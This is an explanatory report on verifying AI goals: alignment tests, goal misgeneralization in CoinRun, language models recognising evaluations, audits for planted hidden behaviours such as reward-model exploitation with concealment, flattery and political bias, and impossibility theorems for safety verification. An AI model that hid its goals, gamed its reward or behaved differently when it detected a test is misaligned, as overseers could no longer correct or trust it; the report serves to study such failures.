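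The same caution applies to activity inside the network. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that predicts how well a conversation will end, a kind of value estimate. To show that the model uses it, they would have to change the pattern and see whether the answers change accordingly. Even then, the model might use the pattern this way only in the conversations they tested. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it difficult to reliably extract even the "beliefs" of a black-box model, and a proof that the model never gives advice it believes to be harmful would require this.

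Finally, the goal may not be stored separately anywhere in the model. A researcher could still try to calculate it from the model's probabilities, using Cao and colleagues' formula for agents that favour better actions, but the formula gives a different reward for each value function the researcher assumes. If the assumed value is zero everywhere, the reward for each token is proportional to the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The model's goal would then be to write whatever it was already likely to write, which is true of every language model, harmless or dangerous.

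## Tests of whether a system's goals match the intended ones

Designers who cannot prove that a robot has the right goals might still be able to test it. Brown and colleagues show that a short test can prove that a robot's goals match the tester's if the robot reasons perfectly and answers truthfully. However, experiments on trained networks suggest that real systems may do neither.

### What a robot must do to pass

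Suppose the tester's goal is a reward function R. A robot's policy π′ is *ε-value aligned* with R in an environment if, in every state *s*,

V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε

Here V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from *s*, and V^π′(s) is the value of the robot's policy, both calculated with the tester's reward. The difference is what the tester loses by using this robot instead of a perfect one. Exact alignment means ε is zero. The condition covers every state, so a robot that delivers parcels perfectly still fails if it would drive down the stairs after someone set it on the landing.

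A misaligned robot can pass a test, and an aligned one can fail it. Brown and colleagues look for the shortest test that keeps both error rates below chosen limits.

A few questions can prove something about every state only if the robot's answers are connected to its behaviour. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it has its own reward function R′ and takes only actions that are best under R′. The robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is best under R′ is also best under R. The reward functions with this property form the *aligned reward set*.

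This set is smaller than the set of rewards that fit the tester's best policy. For example, it excludes the zero reward, because a robot with that reward has no reason to avoid driving into the stairwell.

### A test with two questions

Suppose the owner cares about how many corridor cells the robot crosses on a trip and how many cells beside the stairwell it crosses. The robot loses 1 point for each corridor cell and 10 points for each stairwell cell. If we ignore discounting, the robot has only two real choices in this building.

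| Destination | Route the owner prefers | Other route |
|---|---|---|
| Room 12 | 6 corridor cells (−6) | 2 corridor cells and 1 stairwell cell (−12) |
| Room 20 | 3 corridor cells and 1 stairwell cell (−13) | 20 corridor cells (−20) |

Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the robot's own rewards for a corridor cell and a stairwell cell. It is certain to choose correctly on the way to room 12 if 6w₁ > 2w₁ + w₂, and on the way to room 20 if 3w₁ + w₂ > 20w₁. These conditions simplify to

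w₂ < 4w₁ and w₂ > 17w₁

Both can hold only if *w*₁ is negative, so the designers don't need a third question to check whether the robot avoids unnecessary corridor cells. The robot passes if its penalty for a stairwell cell is between 4 and 17 times its penalty for a corridor cell.

A robot with rewards of −2 and −12 passes, although neither matches the owner's. A robot with −1 and −2 takes the shortcut to room 12, which loses the owner 6 points, so it is ε-value aligned only if ε is at least 6. A robot with −1 and −30 makes the long detour to room 20 and loses the owner 7 points. A robot whose rewards are both zero fails because zero is not greater than zero.

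In general, the tester writes the reward as a weighted sum of *k* features. For each state *s*, each best action *a* and each worse action *b*, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

w′ · (Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0

Φ(s,a) gives the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the tester's best policy. If every inequality holds, the tester's best policy is also best under the robot's reward, and every action the tester considers worse is strictly worse under that reward too, so a rational robot never takes those actions. A computer can remove the redundant inequalities, which leaves a short test that works for any number of robots.

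### Which questions are enough

The tester does not have to see the robot's weights directly. Brown and colleagues prove that any of four kinds of question is enough.

| What the tester asks for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The weights | 1 |
| The rewards of individual states | At most *k* |
| The values of states and of actions | At most *k*(*d* + 1) |
| Preferences between pairs of trips | A number that grows only logarithmically with the required precision |

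Here *d* is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. With two features, and a robot that either reaches the cell it aimed for or slips into one other cell, six values are enough. The tester subtracts the discounted value of what follows an action from the action's value to get the immediate reward, then solves for the weights. A value function reveals the goal in this special case, but only if the tester knows the effects of each action in the building and the values are exactly right for the robot's own reward, which learned values rarely are.

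A tester who asks only what the robot does cannot run an exact test. Suppose the robot turns towards the stairwell at one junction once in 1,000 times, at random. It would still answer 100 questions about that junction correctly with a probability of about 90%, and no finite number of questions reduces this probability to zero. Assuming that the robot is rational doesn't help, because a rational robot with zero reward everywhere could also answer correctly by luck. If the tester can read the probability of each action, checking every state gives an exact test. This is feasible for a map with 100 cells but not for every possible camera image.

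### Two environments that cover infinitely many

A test in one environment is normally weak evidence about a system's goals in another. But Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can construct any environment needs only two to cover an infinite family of environments.

The tester scales the rewards so that the worst cell is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other cell, the robot can either stay forever or accept a gamble that moves it permanently to the best cell with probability α and to the worst with probability 1 − α. If a cell is worth 0.6 to the robot, it should stay when α is below 0.6 and gamble when α is above 0.6.

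The first environment sets α slightly below the tester's value for each cell, and the second sets it slightly above. If the robot always stays in the first environment and always gambles in the second, its own reward for every cell must lie within the margin that the tester chose, which is

ε(1 − γ) / 2

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, out of a possible total of 100, the margin is 0.05. For the cell worth 0.6, the robot must therefore stay when the gamble has a 55% chance of winning and gamble when the chance is 65%. Rewards within this margin guarantee ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and the same or a lower discount factor, whatever its actions do, because the errors at each step add up to a loss of at most ε.

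The two tests are longer than they sound because each requires a complete policy. In a building with 100 cells, the robot makes 98 choices in each environment. The theorem also covers only states that appeared in the test, so if no test cell had a blue door that opened onto the stairwell, it can't be used to predict what the robot would do at one. The tester would have to use a simulator, because the robot must be able to jump from any cell to the bottom of the stairs.

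### Results in grids and in a driving simulator

Brown and colleagues tried their tests on random grid worlds with 50 randomly generated misaligned agents. The tests that used weights or preferences made no errors, as the theory predicts. One grid was an island with a goal worth 50 points and water cells worth −50. Two comparisons of trips were enough for the test in that grid.

Three other tests checked only the agent's actions, and all of them could pass a misaligned agent. The most accurate checked every step of a few informative trips and was nearly perfect. Another checked fewer states, one for each non-redundant inequality, but passed misaligned agents more often. The third checked states where a wrong action would be especially bad. It needed more checks as the grids grew, even when the goal stayed equally simple.

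The driving experiment dropped the assumption that the tester has a written reward function. A program showed a simulated person pairs of car trips, learned from the person's choices, and kept the most useful pairs as a test. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one used only six of the original 100 pairs. Showing the person more than 50 pairs brought little improvement.

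In a small pilot with real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would have been right roughly half the time, because they had tried to make about half of the reward functions aligned. Even the 72% is doubtful, because they decided which reward functions were truly aligned by looking at one trip for each, a procedure they describe as "unjustified". They could check the answers for the simulated person against its fixed goal, but they have no such reference for real people.

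### What remains without the assumptions

A trained network may not be rational in the required sense, which is that a single reward function explains its actions. If it isn't, the tester can't use its answers about rewards to prove anything about its behaviour in untested states. The exhaustive check of action probabilities still works, but only if the tester can list the states. If the network departs only slightly from rationality, the tester can leave out questions on which the two options differ by less than ε. This makes the test more tolerant, but it no longer provides a proof.

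The assumption of shared features is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose the robot's reward is the owner's plus 50 points for reaching a blue door. The robot passes the two-question test because neither question involves a blue door, but it then heads for the first blue door it sees. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be complicated functions learned by a network, and that some robots can detect when their existing features fail to explain what a person wants. This may reduce the number of missing features, but it doesn't show that none are missing. Without the assumption, the exact result holds only where the missing features make no difference.

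If a system may answer untruthfully, tests that rely on the weights, values or preferences it states cannot prove that its goals match the intended ones. Training may have shaped a language model's answers about its goals separately from its actions. A tester can instead observe the system's choices in constructed environments, where its behaviour is the answer. But the result applies outside the test only if the system makes its choices in the same way there.

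A tester who does not know the intended goal exactly must estimate it. Passing the test then shows only that the system's goals match the estimate, so any error in the estimate is also an error in the test.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on learned goals that differ from the intended ones use simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 points for collecting a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated many levels, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

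The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function had been correct throughout, but "collect the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same score on every training level, just as room 12 and the blue door did for the delivery robot.

The agent had a policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic). Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. Someone who inspected the value function could therefore have detected the problem if they had thought to remove the coin.

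The critic would still have been a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. It gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall at the end of each level. When the researchers made this wall passable, an agent that followed the critic should have stopped there, but the trained agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value the wall. Neither had learned the intended goal. This is direct evidence against assuming that a trained agent is rational with respect to its own value function.

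Other games produced similar results. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another, rewarded only for opening chests, learned to collect keys because keys had been scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it gathered far more than it could use.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough to make the agent pursue it anywhere. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, by contrast, the agent kept relying on location until the region where the goal could appear was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the right goal from the original training levels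 if it could continue learning on the new ones without rewards. All these remedies require someone to anticipate which feature might mislead the agent or to give it access to the new conditions.

Experiments on language models have found related results, although they cannot separate two possible goals as cleanly as moving a coin does. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Betley and colleagues that training a language model on a narrow task can make it misaligned much more broadly. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models given extra training on descriptions of evaluation procedures then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. The models may have become better at recognising safety tests rather than safer.

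### When different goals pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines what tests can reveal if a system's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being tested. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The testers observe the system in only a finite set of situations.
2. The system's behaviour may depend on a signal that is correlated with testing, such as the style of the questions.
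3. At least two possible goals lead to the same behaviour in all the tested situations but to different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can determine which of the two goals the system has. At each step of a test, the testers choose their question in the same way for both systems, and both systems give each answer with the same probability. Every possible transcript therefore has the same probability under both goals, as does every score calculated from the transcripts.

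Accepting the third assumption means accepting most of the conclusion, and the theorem does not establish how likely that assumption is to hold for a particular system. The assumption resembles the earlier example of two buildings that differ only on untested wet tiles. The second assumption adds to the problem, because a system that responds to signs of testing can behave differently in use even when the task is the same.

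Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always had guardrails in testing, but only half the time in deployment. One agent was always careful, and the other took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Their failure rates over 100,000 trials in each setting were as follows.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
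| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The second agent can behave differently in tests without understanding that it is being tested, because it only has to respond to something that happens to be more common in tests.

To show that a language model can behave in this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions indicated a test and another when they indicated ordinary use. The model made no errors on new prompts. But when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, it gave the intended label only 16% of the time, and two thirds of the time it gave no valid label at all. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but testers who varied their wording would soon have noticed that something was wrong with this one.

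Ordinary testing is still useful despite the theorem. As Santos-Grueiro points out, tests can still find failures and put an upper limit on how often they occur under the tested conditions. They don't establish why the system behaves well. That limit may be all the owner needs if the system operates only under those conditions.

The results also carry over to real use to the extent that the system cannot tell the difference. Let *I* be the amount of information that the system's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test, assuming that tests and real use are equally common. No response can then be more likely in one setting than in the other by more than

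√(2I)

If the surroundings give no information about which setting the system is in, *I* is zero and the system behaves the same in both. If *I* is 0.005 nats (the natural unit of information), the probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the system can always tell the settings apart, *I* is 0.69 and the formula gives a number above 1, which places no limit on the difference. The value of a test therefore depends partly on how realistic it is.

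### How well models recognise tests

Current language models can often tell whether they are being evaluated. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them to identify the evaluations. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that open models' ability to recognise evaluations increases predictably with model size.

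These figures measure the models' ability when asked. They do not show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it would then behave differently. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the models' judgements came from which model had written the transcript, which should have been irrelevant.

Testers can look for signs in a model's responses that it has recognised a test, but this misses many cases. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found a pattern in each one's internal activity that distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted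 which responses would mention one. The pattern may partly reflect differences in style and subject between benchmark questions and ordinary conversations.

Recognising a test can also affect a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers changed the models' safety-related behaviour by changing the internal activity associated with this recognition. This suggests that suppressing that activity during a test could be a partial remedy, though nobody can be sure that the suppression is complete. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

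### Looking for hidden goals inside a model

The indistinguishability theorem applies only to evidence from behaviour, so researchers have also searched for goals inside models. They test these searches by planting a goal in a model and checking whether others can find it.

In an experiment that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, one team trained a language model to exploit known errors in the reward model used for its training, and not to admit this. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three identified the goal. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

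One model and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

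The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool. This tool used a second model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. The method does not involve looking inside the model under investigation.

The tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did less well. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. The average success rate on these hardest models was 22% across all tools. One of the internal tools, intended to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator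 to pursue false leads.

In some cases, though, internal evidence helped. One model was biased against AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in only one of 16 attempts by conversation, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into recognisable concepts. The tool identified concepts related to regulation and criticism of government, which gave the investigator topics to ask about. In other cases the tools produced relevant evidence but the investigator could not interpret it, so a more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

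These success rates may overstate how often an investigator would find goals that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a goal that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely. The investigator also knew there was something to find, and it had ten guesses. In a real audit, nobody knows whether the system has hidden goals, how many it has, or whether a short description would fit them.

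Suppose the designers think there is a 10% chance that their model has a hidden goal. If an audit would detect such a goal 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 4.5%. With a detection rate of 22%, it falls only to about 8%.

Repeating the audit may add little, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. The investigator, using ordinary conversation, found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. For the same reason, finding one hidden goal does not rule out others. If a model had both of these behaviours, an investigator who correctly reported the first would probably still miss the second.

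## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 claim to prove that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. Many of their arguments are based on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, so how much they prove depends largely on what that theorem rules out.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that runs the first on its own code, then loops for ever if the prediction is "finishes" and stops if the prediction is "runs for ever". The prediction would be wrong either way.

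An always-correct safety verifier would solve the halting problem. Take any program P and write this controller for the delivery robot:

1. Stand still and run P.
2. If P finishes, drive into the stairwell.

For any program P, one can build a controller that is safe exactly when P runs forever. A verifier that correctly sorted all controllers into safe and unsafe could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which no algorithm can do.

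Rice's theorem extends this to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. If a program that never does anything lacks the property, step 2 becomes "behave like a program that has it". If the idle program has the property, step 2 becomes "behave like a program that lacks it". Either way, deciding whether the new program has the property would reveal whether P finishes.

The theorem therefore rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It leaves several things possible:

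- **A proof for one program.** Klein and colleagues proved the seL4 kernel correct without a method that works for all software.
- **A procedure for a restricted class.** An ordinary feed-forward network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so the robot's step 1 could not run inside it.
- **A verifier that rejects some safe programs.** Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the Linux kernel. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe.

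Designers usually need a proof only for the controller they have built, and they can choose a design that is easy to verify. Someone who must judge programs written by strangers or by an AI system is closer to the situation in the theorem, but can still reject any program that comes without a proof.

### The June 2026 theorem

In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no verifier for highly expressive AI systems can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. A highly expressive system can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory. An infallible verifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one runs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

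For systems with unlimited inputs, the proof uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic and has mechanically checkable proofs has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) also argues from Gödel's and Turing's results that the behavior of sufficiently expressive AI systems is undecidable.

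For finite systems, Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. According to the theorem, no procedure can list all the sentences of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. The proof uses a sentence that describes a complete run of a program P. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when P finishes. If each structure represents a possible combination of hardware and surroundings, no algorithm can decide for every safety requirement whether it holds in all such combinations.

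These assumptions fit real machines poorly. No real machine has unlimited memory, and the second argument needs finite structures with no upper limit on their size. If the designers assume that no building has more than a million cells, the question becomes decidable. Even without such a limit, a particular requirement may have a proof that covers every size, as the robot's barrier certificate covers journeys of any length.

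Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can check one fixed finite system, but adds that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. If P and PSPACE are different, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every instance in polynomial time. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no method can be faster than exponential, but this does not follow from that assumption. Like the worst-case results for ReLU networks, PSPACE-hardness does not establish how long it takes to verify a particular network.

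The three-way conflict accurately describes verifiers in general. For example, the tools in the 2026 competition gave up completeness whenever they ran out of time. But the theorems do not establish Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion that generality and certified safety cannot go together. A computer with the seL4 kernel can run any program that fits in its memory, yet Klein and colleagues proved that no such program can alter memory it has no permission to change.

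### The November 2026 theorem

Pérez-Acle's paper, also a single-author preprint, concerns a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a computer can check in finite time. The programs can express any computation and have no limit on time or memory.

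The paper asks whether such rulebooks could cover every case for three simple rules.

| Rule | Certificates for all violations? | Certificates for all compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A recording of the robot falling proves that it broke the first rule, but no recording can prove that it will never break it. The second rule compares two outputs. Outputs that have matched so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, it may only be slower. The third rule covers infinitely many requests, and an unanswered request may still be answered later.

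Pérez-Acle proves that finite evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if some finite record guarantees compliance whatever happens later. Such a record can exist for "publish a signed statement before acting", but not for rules that require something "never" or "always eventually" to happen. This result is useful to people writing specifications, but many of the most important safety requirements contain the word "never", so finite evidence cannot confirm compliance with them.

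The paper also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify, assuming the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because it would certify an unsafe program, so the program searches for ever and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

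Programs like this are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all those known to be unsafe. These tiny programs are hardly representative of what an AI assistant writes, and an assistant trying to get past the gatekeeper would not write programs at random.

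#### Time limits and finite memory

With a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program until the limit. But a program can run the gatekeeper's checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough, the program has time to do this before the limit, which makes the verdict wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take as long as the time limit on some programs, up to a constant factor. In the worst case, it is no faster than running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action.

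Limited memory has a similar effect. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself, but with 100 bits that could take about 10³⁰ steps. A checker that is always correct for all such programs also needs roughly as much memory as they do.

These results for finite machines still assume that a program can simulate its own checker. An AI agent that writes and runs code might do this, but a fixed network that classifies images or steers a robot cannot. The relevant limits for such a network are the NP-completeness results for ReLU networks.

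Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can work, provided it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may omit other safe programs, sometimes many of them. In an experiment with all possible machines of a simple kind, a rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden instruction accepted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states but 47.3% of those with five.

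### The "Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) presents five mathematical arguments that safe, highly capable AI is impossible. The paper is another single-author preprint, and the formal computer verification of its arguments was still in progress when it appeared.

One argument is that safety is computationally hard to check. Suppose a system receives inputs of *m* bits, and its error rate is the share of possible inputs on which it acts unsafely. Yao proves that checking whether this rate is below a limit is coNP-complete when the limit is smaller than 2⁻ᵐ, so no known method is fast in every case. A single unsafe input gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so the result applies only to requirements that allow no unsafe inputs.

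Yao nevertheless applies the proof to a permitted error rate of one in a billion. The proof covers that rate only for inputs of 29 bits or fewer, because 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits, falls below one in a billion at 30 bits. An input of 29 bits has at most 537 million possible values, and a computer can check them all. For larger inputs, about 3 billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, by the rule of three. Großmann, who also argues that alignment is unsolvable, cites Yao only for the narrower claim that verification is coNP-complete in some settings.

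Safe networks can fill a whole region of the space of possible weights, contrary to another argument that they have "measure zero" there, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. The proof relies on finding a tiny change in the weights that makes any safe network unsafe. This fails for a network that is safe by some margin, because a small enough change uses up only part of that margin. The robot's speed network is a counterexample, since it respects its limit for every pair of output weights between 0 and 1.25, and these pairs fill a square. In Yao's own experiment, 0.37% of 50,000 random policies met the chosen safety threshold.

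Two further claims assume that safe behaviour is rare. The argument that training will almost never find a safe policy has as an axiom that the set of safe policies is extremely thin. A calculation of the scarcity of safe policies assumes that exactly one possible behaviour is safe, but a delivery robot can avoid a stairwell in many ways.

### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but propose to avoid it by design. Developers would start with a finite set of verified parts, combine them only in ways that preserve the verified property, and force every system to halt after a limited number of steps.

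A system that halts can still be unsafe. For example, a robot could drive into a stairwell and then switch itself off. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that halting makes alignment decidable. If every input has the same fixed length, a computer could in principle run the system on each one and check the output. But even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 24,576 bits, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as a tractable number of states, but a computer checking a billion states per second would take 38 million years to check that many.

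If a program's inputs have no size limit, its safety can be undecidable even when it always halts. Suppose that on trip number *n*, the robot runs a program P for *n* steps and drives into the stairwell if P has finished by then. The robot always decides in finite time, but it is safe on all trips only if P runs forever, so a general test for safety would also solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle uses a program of this kind to show that guaranteed halting is not enough. Designers can restore decidability by limiting the number of trips.

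Their output filter is more practical. A "judge" function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a fallback it accepts. This guarantees that every output passes the judge, provided both programs halt. Like a shield, the filter depends on a correct world model and a safe fallback.

Loops are a further difficulty because an agent can call a language model again and again, even if the model stops after a fixed number of tokens each time. Even if a judge approves each answer separately, the whole sequence may be unsafe. Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the entire system, which would limit how long it can do harm and give people regular opportunities to check it. They also suggest a penalty that grows with running time, but this is much weaker because it works only if the system pursues the goal that includes the penalty.

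### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, and it assumes that the result of a change depends only on how the system behaves, not on its code. Ordinary training doesn't satisfy this assumption, because two networks with identical behaviour but different weights can behave differently after the same training step. Designers can also avoid the problem by permitting only certain changes, such as those that keep the weights within a certified range.

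A supervisor does not have to reproduce the reasoning of the system it supervises. For example, a small, unchanging program can check a proof that a much more capable system found. This weakens the paper's argument that supervision by another AI doesn't help, since the supervisor must be just as expressive and needs a supervisor of its own.

#### The Löbian obstacle

A different problem arises when the system itself must approve its successor. Suppose a robot reasons in a formal system T and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It wants to install a faster version of itself that follows the same rule. To approve the new version without predicting its every action, the robot would have to prove this in T for any action:

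*If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.*

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system like T cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's stronger theorem, from 1955, states that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if T already proves S.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's theorem that only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system T proves "if T proves S, then S", and add to T the assumption that S is false. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove S, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent. The assumption that S is false therefore contradicts T, so T proves S.

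The robot can therefore get the assurance it needs only for actions it can already prove safe. This defeats the purpose of building a successor that finds proofs the robot could not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

There are several partial ways round it:

- **Weaker successors.** A stronger formal system can prove a weaker one sound. Designers can start with a tower of 100 systems, each able to vouch for the one below, but the robot can then replace itself only 99 times.
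- **Direct proofs about behaviour.** If the successor is an ordinary steering controller, the robot can verify it with a barrier certificate and need not trust its reasoning.
- **A fixed checker.** Every successor must submit its proofs to the same small program. The people who built the first robot already trusted T, so they can go on trusting the checker, but the robot can never replace it with one that uses stronger axioms.
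- **Probabilities instead of proofs.** Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, as long as it knows them only approximately. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm, the logical inductor, that learns to trust its own future beliefs. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it is far too slow to use.

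The obstacle affects systems that require a proof before every change. It does not imply that a system that changes itself will become unsafe, or that people outside the system cannot verify the new version.

### Limits of computation and limits of knowledge

In Pérez-Acle's setting, the gatekeeper knows the rule and can read the whole program, so the only obstacle is computation. For example, a controller might check each even number from 4 upwards and drive into the stairwell if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have verified up to 4 × 10¹⁸ but have neither proved nor disproved in general. A computer that could perform infinitely many steps could determine whether the controller is safe, because the code contains all the necessary information.

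Such a computer would not help the robot at the junction with the hidden drop, because calculation cannot replace going and looking. It also could not work out whether the owner wants parcels to go to room 12 or to a blue door, so the owner would have to say which.

Sometimes a safety proof needs a fact that nobody can supply in time. Großmann describes an AI system that helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind. The work may be harmless by every standard available at the time, but a new pathogen that relies on a similar interaction may appear later, and the same knowledge could then help someone cause harm. Even a verifier with unlimited computing power could not have deduced this from what anyone knew when the company asked for help.

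## When the evidence justifies deployment

Suppose the designers of the delivery robot have a proof about its shield, a few hundred test runs and a sensor that stops the motors on a wet floor. None of these alone shows that the robot is safe enough to use, so someone has to judge whether together they do. In many industries, engineers set out that judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry adopted formal safety cases in 1965. Other fields have followed, including healthcare, car making and the management of high-rise buildings.

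### A safety case for the delivery robot

A safety case starts with a main claim, which engineers divide into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a proof, test results or an inspection record. In the argument, they explain why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why these together establish the main one. They also list their assumptions.

The main claim for the robot could be that, on a dry floor, it falls into the stairwell on fewer than one trip in 100,000.

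| Smaller claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| If the robot can stop within half a metre, the shield always brakes in time | A proof about the monitor, its reaction time and the map | Proof |
| The robot needs more than half a metre on fewer than 1% of stops | 300 braking runs, none of them too long | Tests |
| The shield has to brake for the stairwell on fewer than one trip in 1,000 | 3,000 trips with a barrier across the stairs, during which the shield never had to brake | Tests |
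| The robot does not drive on a wet floor | A moisture sensor that cuts the power to the motors | Fallback |
| The map shows every drop | Two engineers walked the floor with the map | Judgement |

Multiplying the two test results gives an upper limit on how often the robot falls. If the shield has to brake on fewer than one trip in 1,000, and the brakes fail fewer than one time in 100, the robot falls on fewer than one trip in 100,000. Each result holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

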